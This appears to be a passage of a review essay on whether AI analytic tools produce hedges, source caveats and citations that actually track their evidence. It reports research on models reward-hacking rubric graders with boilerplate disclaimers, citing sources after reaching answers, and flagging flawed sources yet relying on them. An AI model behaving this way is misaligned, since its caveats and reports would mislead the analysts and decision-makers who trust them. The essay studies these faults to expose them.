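With a weak grader, the reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. In medicine, the whole panel rejected a growing share of the criteria that the grader newly marked as satisfied, from 39% to 65% over training. With a strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

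Reviewers of intelligence products would recognize some of the errors. In about 17% of the cases where the grader wrongly gave credit, the answer contained the main claim but not the reason, contrast or qualifier that the criterion also required. A grader that made this mistake on an analytic product would accept "our confidence is low" as an explanation of why confidence is low. In another 21%, the answer only touched on the right topic.

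A better grader did not remove the problem, because the rubrics were also flawed. On the medical questions, the panel of three judges preferred the trained model's answers 85.8% of the time when they used the rubric, but without it they preferred the model's answers from before this training 78.4% of the time. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained about one point for completeness but lost nearly three for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness.

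Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is how the rubrics were weighted. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something made up 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content made up 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. They note that a model can meet safety criteria by "appending boilerplate disclaimers".

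By their figures, an answer could contain every required element, fail every check for errors and unwanted content, and still score about 90%. A rubric drawn from ICD 203 would probably also reward required content more than the absence of errors, since most of the nine tradecraft standards require something to be in the product. The accuracy standard is an exception, but a grader usually cannot apply it when the product is written because the forecast event has not happened yet.

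The link between the make-up of the rubrics and the decline in quality is a correlation, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. They trained each version only once, and their judges were also models, which may miss the same faults as the graders. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that faults in a grader cause such behaviour. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they gave a model grader known biases and could then reliably produce models that exploited them. *RubricArmor* (2026) reports that existing remedies act during training and do not repair defects in the rubrics.

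Other kinds of scoring push a model towards fewer hedges. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". If that answer and a wrong one both score zero, a model that is only 10% sure does better on average by guessing. The tenth test gives partial credit but may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a made-up claim. Human raters can have a similar effect. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which summarises earlier research, they often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and models trained to predict human ratings inherit the preference.

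So one kind of score favours adding caveats and another favours leaving them out, regardless of how good the evidence is. A model trained on both could learn to answer short questions confidently and to hedge whenever the request looks like a report. This is a guess based on the incentives, and none of these researchers tested it, but it would explain how one model could be both overconfident and full of caveats.

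### Instructions that demand a section every time

An agency can get the same result without any training by telling its tool to include an analysis of alternatives in every product. The fact that the analysis appears then gives readers no information, so they can learn only from its content.

Suppose an analyst asks why a ferry service stopped for one day, and the file includes the harbourmaster's order closing the port for a storm. A model instructed to "always give two alternatives" has no good way to comply. It may suggest that the operator had a labour dispute or that the navy needed the harbour, and a busy reader may take these ideas more seriously than they deserve. The instruction ignores ODNI's condition that alternatives be plausible.

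The closest experiment tested a method that Lin and colleagues built to avoid fine-tuning. They placed a general instruction and as few as three fixed examples in front of every request to a pretrained model. Each example began by affirming the question and ended with a summary that included safety disclaimers. On a set of 1,000 requests, their best models matched or beat versions that developers had fine-tuned in the usual way.

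A few fixed examples were therefore enough to supply much of an assistant's style. An agency could probably get the look of a compliant product just as easily, by putting three sample assessments into its tool's prompt. This evidence is indirect, because Lin and colleagues did not test whether the disclaimers suited the requests, and their examples differ from an explicit order to include a section. An agency could also ask for something better than a section. "Name the report that would change this judgement" is as short as "include a paragraph on uncertainty", but a model cannot answer it properly without using the file.

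### Reasons to expect more than imitation

A language model often has usable information about when it is likely to be wrong, whereas the corridor student has no idea where the goal is. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Saurav Kadavath and others, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, as evidence that a model's answers to direct questions and its internal activity both help to predict whether it is right. They also cite methods published between 2023 and 2025 that detect false statements by comparing a model's answers to related questions.

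"Why Language Models Hallucinate" opens with an example in which a leading open model was asked for first author Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. Anyone who saw the three answers together would conclude that the model was guessing, but each answer was just a date with no hedge.

This kind of self-knowledge is only part of what an analyst's tool needs. A model may be rightly sure that a report describes an order to attack, while the source who passed on the order habitually exaggerates. To caveat the report properly, the model has to judge the source as well as its own reading.

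A model may have learned from other documents how to match caveats to evidence. In the simplified case, a model that could tell thin reporting from strong would cut its average penalty from 1 bit to 0.72, so pretraining rewards using any clue to what the writer knew. Many public documents also contain both the evidence and the caveat. A medical paper may report that a trial had 30 patients and later warn that the sample was small. A judge may explain that a witness stood far from the scene and then give his testimony little weight. A model that has read enough of these documents could infer why careful writers hedge and apply the lesson to intelligence reports. None of the studies above tests whether models do this, but the possibility is the strongest reason to doubt that imitation must be superficial.

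Fine-tuning can also teach substance if the task is narrow. When Gudibande and colleagues trained their 13-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs like those in the factual test, its accuracy rose from 20% to 27%, compared with 31% for ChatGPT. Describing sources from a file is a fairly narrow task, so an agency with good examples of it might do better than the general results suggest.

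Reinforcement learning can also help when the reward depends on being right. As Gao noted, a model that is consistently overconfident or underconfident earns less reward than one whose confidence matches its accuracy. An agency could use forecasting questions whose outcomes it already knows, but it would have to make sure the model had not read about those outcomes in pretraining.

All of this assumes that the documents have reasons behind their wording. The Cipher Brief opinion piece that warned tradecraft might become performative blames years of administrative formalisation. As an example of misplaced care, it compares the detail of the endnote formatting rules to *The Chicago Manual of Style* and criticises the guidance for saying little about visual and digital media.

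If the opinion were even partly right, better access to the evidence would help less. Suppose half of the analysts in the simplified case hedge every judgement from habit, while the rest keep to 80% and 20%. Together they hedge 90% of the thin cases and 60% of the strong ones, so their hedges carry about 0.09 bits of information about the strength of the evidence, a third of the earlier figure. A model that imitated these analysts perfectly would produce hedges no more informative than theirs, even if it saw every raw report. A reviewer who found its caveats generic might blame the model for a habit it had learned from the analysts.

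The Cipher Brief piece also argues that AI tools can now test judgements against rival hypotheses at scale, a task that has taken analysts a great deal of time. A model used this way could put more work into its alternatives paragraph than went into many of the paragraphs it learned from.

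## Do a model's hedges track what it knows?

Researchers can test whether a model's hedges carry information, whatever caused the model to write them. They compare intrinsic confidence, which is how certain the model is, with expressed confidence, which is how certain its wording sounds to a reader. They usually estimate intrinsic confidence by asking the same question many times and measuring how often the model repeats an answer. If it gives a dozen different answers in twenty tries, each one needs a hedge, but a hedge adds little if the answer is the same every time. A model has faithful calibration when its intrinsic and expressed confidence agree claim by claim. Neither kind of confidence is the same as the confidence level in an analytic product.

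The experiments used factual questions, mathematics problems and similar tasks, not intelligence products.

### Measuring the gap

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, set out the method that later studies adapt. It has four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims. "Barack Obama is an American politician. I think he was born in 1961" contains two claims, and only the one about his birth has a hedge.
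2. Estimate intrinsic confidence. The researchers put the same question to the model 20 more times, and a model grader checks whether each new answer contradicts the claim. If 5 of the 20 do, intrinsic confidence is 0.75.
3. Score expressed confidence. A model grader reads the answer and estimates, from 0 to 1, how probable a reader would think the claim is, going only by the wording.
4. Take the gap between the two numbers for each claim, average the gaps, and subtract the average from 1.

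For *n* claims with expressed confidence *e* and intrinsic confidence *c*, the faithfulness score is

F = 1 − (|e₁ − c₁| + … + |eₙ − cₙ|) ÷ n

A score of 1 means every claim sounds exactly as certain as the model is. The score falls when the model hedges a claim it always repeats or flatly states one it keeps changing.

Suppose a model reads the file on the border town and makes three claims. In 20 further runs, 19 are consistent with the claim that an officer asked for bridging equipment, 12 with the claim that the army is preparing for its exercise, and 6 with the claim that the fuel trucks are still at the depot. The model could call all three claims "likely", which a grader might score at 0.70, or it could fit the wording to each claim.

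| Claim | Intrinsic confidence | "Likely" throughout | Gap | Matched wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer asked for bridging equipment | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Army is preparing for its exercise | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Trucks are still at the depot | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Average gap | | | 0.25 | | 0.02 |
| F | | | 0.75 | | 0.98 |

Labeling all three claims "likely" makes the intercept sound doubtful and the trucks probable. It still scores 0.75, better than the 0.62 the model would get for stating all three as certain.

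### Why a blanket hedge scores well

Averaging F over many questions can mislead because the result depends on how confident the model is. Suppose its intrinsic confidence is 0.95 on 90 questions and 0.25 on another 10. If it never hedges, its average F is 0.88, even though it states 10 guesses as facts.

Yona and colleagues therefore also use a binned version, conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). They sort the answers into ten bands of intrinsic confidence, average F within each band, and average the results across the bands, so a band with few answers counts as much as one with many. In the example, only two bands contain answers and the score drops to 0.60.

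They give 0.5 as the baseline for cMFG, because a model scores that if it always sounds certain or picks its level of certainty at random. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) calls 0.5 the worst case, in which wording and confidence are completely uncorrelated. But writers who ignore their own confidence don't always score 0.5. If intrinsic confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and every claim has the same expressed confidence *d*, the average gap between the two is (d² + (1 − d)²) ÷ 2, which gives these writers the scores below.

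| Wording that ignores intrinsic confidence | Score |
|---|---|
| Always certain | 0.50 |
| Random choice between complete certainty and complete doubt | 0.50 |
| Random choice anywhere between them | 0.67 |
| Always "likely", scored at 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Always a middling hedge, scored at 0.50 | 0.75 |

So the baseline of 0.5 holds for a writer who is always certain, but for random wording only if it jumps between the extremes. A writer who puts "perhaps" in front of everything scores 0.75, even though this gives readers no information. The score is therefore a poor test for surface compliance, because it doesn't penalize stock hedging. A model that moves from 0.52 to 0.70 may have started matching its hedges to its confidence, or it may only have started hedging.

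A correlation between expressed and intrinsic confidence helps distinguish hedges that track what a model knows from blanket hedges, which cannot produce such a correlation. Most of the studies report a figure like this, and it is usually less favorable than the main score.

### What models do unprompted, and when told to hedge

Yona and colleagues tested three sizes of Google's Gemini, plus OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure people and works, and Natural Questions, which consists of real users' queries. When the researchers asked only for an answer, the models wrote no hedges at all, and cMFG ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. The models had reason to hedge, since even the highest average intrinsic confidence on PopQA was only about 0.8.

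The researchers then told the models to hedge when they were uncertain. The best result was 0.70, for the largest Gemini model on PopQA. With a few worked examples added, GPT-4 reached 0.63. No result on Natural Questions exceeded 0.59. Even in the best cases, expressed confidence correlated only weakly with intrinsic confidence. Models hedged answers they gave consistently and flatly stated answers they kept changing. These scores may slightly understate the models' performance because they exclude questions that a model declined to answer, and declining is often the right response when a model doesn't know. Under the hedging instruction, models declined about 10% of questions.

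*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with 16 models and ten sets of questions on subjects from trivia to mathematics and science. The models' average scores were between 0.36 and 0.54 without a hedging instruction, and between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best of several instructions for each task. The wording of the instruction made little difference. For 14 of the 16 models, the correlation between average expressed and average intrinsic confidence across tasks and prompts was between −0.22 and 0.23, so how unsure a model sounded on a task was a poor guide to how much its answers there varied.

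Scores from different tasks are not strictly comparable, because some bands can be empty. Two models scored 0.00 on a test of spotting made-up statements, but the lowest possible score with answers in all ten bands is about 0.25, since wording can't be more than 0.5 away from a confidence in the middle of the scale. Some bands must therefore have been empty on that test.

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) reports more favourable results. It compares hedges with whether the answer was right, rather than with how consistently the model gave it. One measure is the average gap between how certain a group of answers sounds and the share of them that are right. Another is the chance that a right answer sounds more certain than a wrong one, which is 0.5 if the hedges are uninformative. The second measure counts a refusal to answer as zero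 confidence.

On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, an instruction to hedge cut Claude Sonnet 4's average gap from 0.54 to 0.20 and raised its chance of sounding surer when right from 0.62 to 0.82. The same instruction had little effect on GPT-5, whose gap stayed at 0.47 and whose chance of sounding surer when right rose only from 0.50 to 0.53. An agency therefore could not assume that a prompt that made one model's hedges informative would work on another model.

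### A private vocabulary

A model's hedges could be informative even if people misread them. Someone who says "perhaps" whenever he is 90% sure will confuse strangers, but a colleague can learn the habit. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such habits in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions.

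For each model and task, the study collected the sentences that contained a given hedge and averaged the model's intrinsic confidence in them. If the average for "I think" was 0.8 on trivia questions, the study treated 0.8 as the meaning of "I think" for that model on trivia. It then checked whether that meaning held on new questions of the same kind and on other tasks.

Within a task, the relation between a model's hedges and its intrinsic confidence held fairly well. Someone who had learned GPT-5's vocabulary on one set of questions would misjudge its intrinsic confidence by about 0.11 on new questions from that set, but by 0.26 on a different task. The errors for Gemini 3.1 Pro were smaller, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its hedges also hardly differed from one another, with average confidence varying by only about 8% of the mean. If the mean were 0.80, most of its hedges would lie within about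 0.06 of that, so "probably" and "possibly" would mean nearly the same thing. Uniform confidence doesn't explain this, since intrinsic confidence generally ran from 0 to 1 within each task.

Most models seemed to rank their hedges in much the same order from task to task, but for some this depended largely on counting the absence of a hedge as one of the expressions. When Liu and Cohan removed that category, the agreement between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, an open model. One small model was unaffected. So whether a model hedged was often informative, but its choice of hedge was much less so. Analysts rely on that choice when they write "likely" rather than "very likely".

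The gap between readers' interpretations and the model's intrinsic confidence was largest for hedges the model used when it was most consistent. Liu and Cohan suggest that models may write these hedges automatically, and that hedges used with low confidence are more likely to be genuine. The automatic hedges are close to the reflexive ones that reviewers worry about, but Liu and Cohan inferred this explanation from the pattern and did not test it directly.

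### How models read estimative words

All of these scores, except Tao and colleagues' and Liu and Cohan's learned vocabularies, depend on how a model grader interprets a hedge, so it matters whether models interpret "likely" as people do.

Yona and colleagues found that their grader's scores generally agreed with a survey in which people gave probabilities for common phrases. But when Liu and colleagues put hedges into 300 answers, they found that the earlier grading method had a correlation of only 0.21 with people's ratings. Using a different model and prompt raised this to 0.67.

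Tao and colleagues tested graders on a more varied set of expressions. They had models write hedged answers, sampled 10,000, and paid online workers to rate how confident each one sounded from 0 to 100. After strict filtering, 1,622 answers remained. GPT-5, using the 2024 study's grading prompt, had a mean squared error of 278, or a typical error of about 17 points. A small model trained on human ratings had a typical error of about 7 points. On ODNI's scale, a 17-point error could turn a 70% "likely" into an 87% "very likely".

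People also disagree about how much confidence a hedge expresses. Tao and colleagues note that 30% and 70% would both be reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple". ODNI's fixed scale removes this ambiguity only if both the writer and the reader use it.

Another difference may be that a model's reading of a hedge depends on whether it already believes the claim. Tao and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Catarina Belem and others, *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, as showing that the numbers models attach to hedges are highly sensitive to their prior beliefs. A model might then take "probably" to mean a higher probability in "the capital of France is probably Paris" than in "the capital of France is probably Lyon". If a grader of intelligence products did the same, it would take "likely" to mean a higher probability in drafts whose judgement it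 shared.

None of these experiments tested ODNI's seven likelihood terms as a set, so how well models interpret or use them is still unknown.

### Uncertainty that a model does not put into words

A model can hedge poorly and still have information about its own uncertainty. Tao and colleagues also asked models to state their confidence as a number. On SimpleQA, GPT-5's numbers had a 0.72 chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one, compared with 0.53 for its hedges, so it had some information about which answers were wrong that its hedges barely conveyed. Claude Sonnet 4 showed the opposite pattern, with 0.49 for numbers and 0.82 for hedges, though refusals may explain part of the hedges' advantage.

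Better evidence would come from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while writing. As its title indicates, *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ziwei Ji and others, 2025) treats verbal uncertainty as a linear feature, meaning a direction in the activations. In principle, researchers could push the activations along that direction to make a model sound more or less sure. Eikema and colleagues describe the paper as using mismatches between internal uncertainty and expressed confidence to detect hallucinations.

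If such mismatches are a useful warning, how sure a model sounds must be at least partly separate from how sure it is. That would explain why instructions can add hedges without making them more accurate. The two could still be related, and a finding about the models in one paper may not apply to other models.

### How much prompts, training and rewriting help

Prompting and fine-tuning have both raised scores on PopQA. The groups used different graders, so small differences between the rows below mean little.

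| Method | Models | cMFG on PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | Gemini (three sizes), GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 0.52–0.54 |
| Instruction to hedge when uncertain | The same five | 0.51–0.70 |
| That instruction plus examples of hedges | Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.60–0.69 |
| The same plus a description of a model that senses its own uncertainty well | The same four | 0.63–0.75 |
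| Fine-tuning on the model's own consistency | Tülu 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and 13B | 0.71–0.79 |
| A middling hedge on every claim | None (arithmetic, with even bands) | 0.75 |

The prompts in the fourth row come from MetaFaith, Liu and colleagues' own method. They had a model write system instructions that describe an assistant with a keen sense of its own uncertainty and give it examples of hedging language. Across all their tasks, these prompts raised average scores by up to 0.30 over no instruction and largely preserved accuracy. Human annotators preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple hedging instruction 83% of the time, which is some evidence that the gain is not just an artifact of the scoring method.

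But the third row shows that examples of hedges produced between about half and three-quarters of the gain on PopQA without mentioning self-knowledge. No MetaFaith score in the table is higher than the score for a constant middling hedge. Liu and Cohan later tried a prompt of this kind on four models and found that it made the hedges more alike in intrinsic confidence. For Llama 3.1 8B, the variation between hedges fell from 29% of the mean to 13%. The prompt may therefore work in good part by teaching models to hedge more, rather than to hedge in the right places.

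Eikema and colleagues went further and fine-tuned models on their own answers with hedges added. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions, used each answer's consistency with the others as a measure of confidence, and looked up the matching hedge in a table. An answer with a confidence between 0.55 and 0.70 got "likely", and one between 0.80 and 0.90 got "very likely". Another model then added the hedge to the sentence. In these training examples, unlike in finished intelligence products, the reason for every hedge was something the model could have access to, namely how much its own answers varied.

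The 13-billion-parameter model's gains carried over to two other sets of questions, with scores of 0.76 and 0.77. Accuracy fell slightly, from 23.6% to 21.9% on PopQA and from 44.7% to 41.4% on Natural Questions. A different table of hedges worked just as well, so an agency could probably train on ODNI's terms and bands instead.

The fine-tuned model varied its hedges. On PopQA, it used "impossible" for about a third of its answers and "certain" for about 2%. But when someone asks who directed *Two of Us*, it now produces sentences like "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of *Two of Us*". The hedge is faithful, because the model would usually name someone else, but the sentence doesn't tell the reader who directed the film. An analyst in that position should write "we do not know who directed it". "Impossible" is worse, because a reader would think the model had ruled the name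 out when it may only have been guessing.

Tao and colleagues also fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 on hedges matched to the consistency of its answers. On a version of Natural Questions, the chance that a right answer sounded surer than a wrong one rose from 0.50 to 0.73. On held-out questions from SimpleQA, which supplied the training questions, it rose only from 0.48 to 0.58.

Developers can also edit a model's answers without changing the model. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that estimates a model's confidence in an answer, corrects the estimate using questions with known answers, picks hedges from a prepared list that should convey that level of confidence to readers, and has a model rewrite the answer with them. With five open models and three sets of questions, this reduced the mismatch between wording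 and accuracy by up to 58%. It also improved what the paper calls faithfulness by up to 66%, though the smallest average improvement, on a multiple-choice test, was only about 10%. This measure is based on how surprised a reader would be on learning whether the answer was right, so it does not show whether hedges match intrinsic confidence. Three language models stood in for the readers.

Rewriting would be easy to add to an existing tool, and the wording would then depend on an estimate instead of a habit. But the editor receives only the answer and a few suggested hedges. It can change "the army will attack" to "the army will probably attack" but can't add that the human source heard about the orders from a cousin. ODNI asks for the reason for the uncertainty as well as its degree. An agency would also need a set of past questions with known answers to correct the estimates, and those are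 scarcer in intelligence work than in trivia.

### From trivia to intelligence assessments

The results carry over best for general writing habits. If models seldom hedge short answers unless asked, and their hedges then have little to do with how consistent their answers are, the presence or absence of a hedge in a model's draft is weak evidence of how sure the model was of that point. An agency can assume its tool has some of these habits until it has checked, although newer models may do better, and Claude Sonnet 4's result shows that a simple instruction can sometimes help a lot.

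The results apply poorly to assessments that rest on sources, because intrinsic confidence measures how much a model's answers vary, not how good the evidence is. If a model repeats the border-town source's claim about orders in all 20 runs, it gets a perfect F for stating the claim without a hedge, even though the source exaggerates. A model can therefore be faithfully calibrated and still leave out the source descriptor.

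Forecasts cause a different problem. Suppose the model is asked about the country that tests a missile in about half of all months, and it writes "there is a roughly even chance of a test this month" in every run. No run contradicts another, so intrinsic confidence may come out as 1. If a grader takes the claim to be "there will be a test", the wording would score about 0.5, and F would be 0.5 for an answer that is exactly right. If the grader takes the claim to be "the chance is roughly even", F would be 1. Yona and colleagues avoided such cases by choosing questions with a single correct answer, but many of the questions decision-makers ask analysts are about future events. Checking whether stated probabilities match events needs a different test, which has to wait for outcomes.

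Length also matters. At least 98% of the answers in Eikema and colleagues' experiment contained a single claim, and they say their method still needs testing on longer texts. In an assessment with many claims, F gives each the same weight. Suppose a product states nine well-established facts correctly and without hedging, then states its main judgement as certain although the model would contradict it in 60% of runs. The average gap is 0.06 and F is 0.94, even though the main judgement, which the decision-maker will act on, is badly overstated.

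## Are source caveats and alternative-views sections connected to the judgement?

Even when a model's hedges match its certainty, the rest of the product may have no bearing on the conclusion. Readers assume that an analyst who describes a source or discusses an alternative took it into account in reaching her judgement. One way to check is to ask what the judgement would have been without it. Nearly all the relevant experiments used general questions, not intelligence reporting.

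### Citations attached after the answer

Tools that answer from documents usually use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection and gives the model the passages that best match a request. The model then writes an answer and cites a passage for each claim. A citation can be correct and still misrepresent where the claim came from. Suppose a model judges a seizure of the border town "unlikely" only because towns seldom change hands, then searches the file and cites the intercept, which mentions equipment the army uses in its autumn exercise. A reviewer would accept the citation as relevant, but the model would have written "unlikely" without the intercept.

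Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also causally influenced it. They use "post-rationalisation" for attaching a source to an answer already formed. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that the answer may come from the model's memory of its training text. ODNI's sourcing rules call for an endnote when a judgement depends on a source, so a correct citation can still break them if the judgement did not depend on the cited document.

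Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer questions from retrieved passages and cite them. They gave it real users' questions with five retrieved passages each and collected its cited answers. They then copied a short phrase from an answer into another passage and asked the question again. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when they had picked it at random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

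Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In one case it correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still available to it. Planting words this way moved between 9% and 15% of citations on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and 3% on web text.

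When they planted words in a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence, and counted any citation of it, the rate was between 79% and 90%. In a control without the planted words, the rate was 100%, because they had chosen passages that the answer cited. Wallat and colleagues had no such control, so most of the citations in their 55% may be ones the model would have given anyway.

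Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same Qwen model with rewards for correct final answers, and found no improvement. Two behaved like the original model, and the third was three points worse on web text. The test would probably have missed a change much smaller than seven points, but the rewards gave the agents no incentive to improve their citations.

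These rates may overstate post-rationalisation. The words the researchers plant put part of the answer in the altered passage, so a model told to answer only from the passages might cite it just to follow that instruction. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often this happened. An intelligence file also differs from a trivia question because a model cannot remember Tuesday's intercept from training and has to get the officer's request from the file. The main judgement is more exposed to post-rationalisation, because a model can reach "unlikely" from general knowledge.

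Removing a cited source and seeing whether the judgement changes is a useful check, but an unchanged judgement does not prove that the source played no part. If two good reports are each enough to support a conclusion, the analyst can lose either one and still reach it, so a reviewer would have to remove both to test whether the judgement depends on them.

### Does a source's record change the answer?

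A model can also describe a source accurately but ignore that description when making its judgement. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested this with 13 models in *What Counts as Evidence?* In their scenarios, two sources disagree about a fact, and the prompt states how often later checks confirmed each source's earlier reports. The researchers asked, in separate requests, which source had the better record and which report the model supported. They then swapped the two records and kept everything else the same. A model that always supported the source with the better record would switch every time, an effect of 100 percentage points.

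| Model | Named the source with the better record | Effect of exchanging the records | Effect of whether reports had separate origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 70 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points | 55 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points | 18 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 points | 27 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 1 point |

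All six models could have written a correct source descriptor, but Qwen3.8-27B's would have had no connection to the choice that followed. A small effect of the sources' records is not always a mistake, since these conflicts have no right answer and a model may have good reason to rely on something else. GPT-5.4's choices depended little on the sources' records but heavily on whether the reports came from separate observations, which analysts also care about. Still, the models differ so much that an agency would learn little about its own tool from results on another.

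Zhang and colleagues also tried to change this behaviour in three Qwen models by presenting the evidence as a structured record and then adding a rule for weighing it. The rule raised the effect of the sources' records by 39 and 47 points in the two larger models. Those models could use the information but did not until the prompt included the rule.

These figures show whether a source's record matters to a model, but not whether the model gives it the right weight. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured the weight on multiple-choice questions with four options. The prompt says that a predictor picked a certain option and that it is right a share *r* of the time. If it errs evenly among the other three options, Bayes' rule says that its pick should multiply the odds on that option by

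3r ÷ (1 − r)

With four options, a predictor that is right 25% of the time is guessing, so its pick should leave the odds of the suggested option unchanged. At 95% accuracy the pick should multiply those odds by 57, and at 5% by about 0.16, which counts against the option. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should therefore make the pick 361 times as strong. On average, it became about 4 times as strong for Qwen 3.5 2B and about 1.5 times as strong for Gemma 4 E2B. Both models moved towards the suggested option even when the prompt said that the predictor was never right. They also moved towards it, though less strongly, when the suggestion came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you".

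Both models have at most a few billion parameters, and Guo and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the test on large ones. GPT-6 Sol's complete reversals suggest that larger models do not necessarily have this fault.

Models do better when the cue is the type of source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models two conflicting records about invented people, buildings and events, each attributed to an invented source. Eleven of the models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. But merely repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference. That would be a serious fault in intelligence work, where several reports may all trace back to one person.

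Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which source was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model's stated view was the opposite of the preference it showed when resolving conflicts. Such a model could write a descriptor that presents one source as more credible, yet base its judgement on the other.

### Noticing a fault and relying on the source anyway

Some models even write down a good reason to distrust a source and then follow it. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace message thread in which four sources estimated the same figure. One source disagreed with the others and backed its estimate with statistics that could not be right, such as a margin of error far too narrow for the size of its sample. They measured its influence as

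(model's estimate − average of the other sources) ÷ (dissenter's estimate − average of the other sources)

so 0 means that the model followed the others and 1 that it followed the dissenter.

When shown only the narrow margin and asked for a statistical review, five of the six models identified the fault every time or nearly every time, and Qwen 32B identified it 95% of the time. In the thread, the fault made little difference. Claude Opus 4.5's average score across three subjects was 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones.

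In one thread, the others put a customer retention rate at about 82% and the dissenter put it at 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the margin suspicious in its reasoning, then told itself to "give significant weight" to the analysis and settled on 52% to 55%, a score of at least 0.82. Across all the threads with this fault, Sonnet 4.5 questioned the statistic 29% of the time and still endorsed the source in 48% of those cases. Opus 4.5 questioned it 15% of the time and still endorsed the source in 65% of those cases.

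Anyone who read only the caveat would think the model had been careful, as they would with the analyst who called her human source an exaggerator and then relied on him.

Instructions were of limited help. A checklist that named the exact statistical faults cut Opus 4.5's reliance on the impossible figures by 0.39, but also cut its reliance on valid ones by 0.18. Pradhan and Goley conclude that such prompts produce blanket scepticism. That seems too harsh for a few of the models, such as GPT-5.4, whose reliance fell by 0.22 on the impossible figures and 0.04 on the valid ones. But the checklist was not this selective with every model, and a real user would not know which fault to list.

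### Does written reasoning show what drove the answer?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning may not show a reviewer the real grounds for a judgement. Guo and colleagues cite *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Miles Turpin and others, 2023) and Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and others, 2025) as evidence that cues can influence a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. In Pradhan and Goley's threads, by contrast, the doubt appears in the reasoning but often has no effect.

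Written reasoning can also affect a model's judgement. The evidence comes from a test of how firmly models hold an estimate, which bears on confidence levels. A judgement that rests on little evidence should move further when new evidence arrives. An observer who began with no view about a coin puts the chance of heads at 50% after one head in two tosses, or after 20 heads in 40. One more head raises the estimate to 60% in the first case but only to 51% in the second.

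In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine open-weight models the results of 64 tosses, followed by some new ones. They used the change in each model's estimates to calculate how many new tosses the original evidence was worth to it. The correct value is 64. The calculated values ranged from 20 to 53 when the models had seen the list of results, and from 9 to 151 when they had seen only the totals. The largest models were no closer than the smallest. When a reasoning step first wrote out the totals, the range was 58 to 67. The models' answers followed the written total even when it was wrong, so the reasoning was affecting the answer.

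Whether reasoning matters therefore seems to depend on the task, as Wallat and colleagues also report from earlier research. Reasoning does not guarantee quality either. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, one small model was candid about a bad reason, writing "I must trust the Dog's intuition" after the prompt said that the user's dog favoured an answer.

The justification in a finished product is weaker evidence of how a model reached its judgement than the model's reasoning is, because the model writes the justification for a reader after reaching a conclusion. Assessments tend to open with the main judgement, so if a model drafts one from top to bottom without reasoning first, the later paragraphs can't have influenced that judgement. A model that does reason first may have weighed the sources properly, but the product looks the same either way.

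### Alternatives that bear on the judgement

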